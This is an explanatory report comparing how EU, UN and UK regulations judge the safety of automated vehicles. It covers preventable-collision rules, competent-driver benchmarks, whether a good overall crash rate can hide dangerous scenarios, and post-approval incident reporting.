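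The European Commission has adopted a stricter rule for automated parking. At speeds up to 30 km/h, the vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in or entering its path. Regulators can demand this more easily in a car park than on a city street, because a slow vehicle can stop in a short distance. The 2026 amendment didn't change the indicative death rate or the requirement to meet both kinds of criteria.

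### Preventable collisions under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems. Its central rule is that the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). The rule applies to each collision, so a manufacturer can't excuse a preventable crash by pointing to millions of safe miles.

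However, the rule doesn't limit the total number of crashes. In Koopman's example of a vehicle that faces 100,000 rare types of hazard, each type might be too unusual to count as reasonably foreseeable. The vehicle could then have many crashes without breaking the rule.

According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, engineers can use statistics on how often scenarios occur to decide which collisions are foreseeable. To decide which are preventable, they compare the automated system with a safe and competent human driver in the same scenario. If the human driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. The result depends on how much skill the engineers assume the human driver has.

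The EU's rule for vehicles that cut in shows how much one assumption can matter. An automated vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle enters its lane, is longer than the time it needs to react and brake. The regulation's published thresholds follow this formula:

**Time needed = v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2**

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the maximum braking, ρ is the reaction time and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary automated vehicle, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. If the speeds differ by 60 km/h, the vehicle needs 1.64 seconds.

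Elsewhere, the same regulation assumes that drivers with right of way take 1.5 seconds to react. With that reaction time and the same brakes, a vehicle would need 3.04 seconds. If another car cut in two seconds before impact, the automated vehicle could therefore prevent the crash, but the slower driver could not. Engineers who used the slower driver as their model would excuse crashes that an automated vehicle could avoid.

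### Is the model driver careful and competent?

A driver model can react and brake competently without being careful. Careful drivers also try to avoid emergencies, for instance by slowing beside parked cars that could hide a child. EU rules require automated vehicles to anticipate hidden pedestrians and similar dangers, but the cut-in formula applies only from the moment the other vehicle enters the lane.

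The Waymo crash near a school in Santa Monica shows how different standards can lead to different conclusions. Waymo says its car slowed by at least 18 km/h before it hit the child, and that an attentive driver, according to its model, would have slowed by only about 5 km/h. The car slowed much more than the modelled driver, but it may have fallen just short of the 20 km/h reduction that the EU requires for a hidden pedestrian. The speeds are rounded, so the shortfall isn't certain.

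Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a way to base the standard on observed driving. Engineers write formulas for relationships on the road, such as the distance to the car ahead, and expert assessors record their opinions of how well people drive. A driver counts as competent if these relationships always stay within acceptable ranges. So far, Tejada and colleagues have demonstrated the method only for keeping a safe distance on motorways. Extending it to the many other scenarios and to different European driving cultures would take much more work.

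The method can show whether experts approve of how a model drives. To find out whether that driving is also safe, researchers would have to check whether drivers who stay within the accepted ranges have fewer crashes. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that working out which collisions a safe and competent driver can prevent is "an important research topic". Until researchers have done more of this work, two engineers could reasonably choose different models and disagree about whether the same collision was preventable.

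### The UN's global rules

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come as two documents, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), because countries belong to different international agreements on vehicle standards and approve vehicles in different ways.

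After the forum's vote, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object. A country that objects won't have to apply it.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the draft UN regulation's central requirement is that a system be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than matching the average human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the global technical regulation sets no single performance threshold and instead requires manufacturers to make a safety case.

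A Japanese official who helped lead the work told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which contains extracts from the meeting reports, also records that China planned to add more detailed provisions to its own version. Some national authorities could therefore apply the same global principle much more strictly than others.

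UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to compare an automated driving system with a human driver. It describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers must explain how they apply this concept, but they may combine several approaches and don't have to treat any one as better than the others. One manufacturer might compare crash rates across the whole operational design domain, while another compares performance scenario by scenario. Only the second comparison would directly show that a system is dangerous in a particular scenario despite a good overall crash rate.

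This flexibility helps because a fixed list of tests that suits a slow shuttle may be useless for a motorway lorry, and it can't include dangers that nobody has thought of. But it also makes the protection against offsetting depend on what the manufacturer chooses to argue and how hard the authority questions it. The guidance was still being revised in September 2026, according to the schedule in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), and in October officials held their first workshop on applying the rules.

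### The UK's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a careful and competent human driver as its standard and provides for a Statement of Safety Principles. In 2022, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law, proposed two routes to authorisation. Koopman and Widen summarise them as approval under the international standards, or assurance of at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection. The Commission also recommended avoiding transferring risk to vulnerable groups.

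This recommendation matters because the driver standard alone doesn't clearly prevent such a transfer of risk. If officials apply the standard to conduct, they will fail a car for endangering pedestrians in a way no careful driver would, however good its overall safety record. If they apply it to crash rates, the same car could pass by being much safer for its occupants. A principle that explicitly protects each group would remove this ambiguity, but it would also need to specify the groups and the baseline.

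Compliance with a crash-rate standard would also be harder to prove in Britain than in the United States because British roads are safer. Koopman and Widen give the British death rate as one death per 192 million miles, compared with one per 74 million in the United States. A fleet would need to drive about 575 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than the British average, which would take more than three years at Waymo's current pace. Careful drivers presumably have a lower death rate than average, so proving that a fleet is safer than they are would take even longer.

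### When would each system find a hot spot?

| Rules | Limit on the total | Limit on single scenarios | Can a good total offset a bad scenario? | Would a hot spot appear before approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No more risk than manual driving; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is indicative | No more risk than manual driving in each safety-relevant scenario, plus tests | No | Probably, if somebody tests the scenario and the vehicle fails often |
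| UN Regulation 157, collision rule | None | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions | No | Yes, if engineers foresee it and the model driver would avoid the crash |
| UN global rules | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver, with no single threshold | Depends on how the manufacturer applies the comparison | Depends on the safety case | Only if the manufacturer or authority looks for it |
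| UK Act | Careful and competent driver | Depends on how the standard and principles apply | Unclear from the driver standard alone | Depends on the evidence officials require |

Even a thorough examination before approval can miss a fault that a later software update introduces. Waymo's school-bus problem came from such an update, so inspectors who tested the earlier software would not have found it. The EU, UK and UN approval systems therefore all need information from vehicles in service.

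The European Commission requires manufacturers to report without delay any collision that causes injury, serious damage or an airbag deployment. They must also report within a month if the vehicle operates outside its design domain or fails to stop safely when necessary. The vehicle must record the software version in use with each event it logs, which would help an authority detect a bad release that might not show up in a pooled crash rate.

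A vehicle that passed a stopped school bus without touching anyone would not trigger the immediate report. The manufacturer would have a month to report the problem if it changed the software to address a significant new safety issue involving an unreasonable risk. A manufacturer with an excellent overall safety record might argue that the issue didn't meet this definition, and wait until its annual report to tell the authority.

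That annual report has to show that the vehicle still meets the performance requirements, including obeying traffic rules. The manufacturer is expected to supply totals per hour or per kilometre, which gives authorities a denominator that US regulators often lack. But a rate over all driving can make a rare failure look negligible, as it did for the invented fleet near stopped school buses. To find where failures are concentrated, the authority would have to use its power to request the supporting data and ask how often the vehicles encountered a stopped bus.
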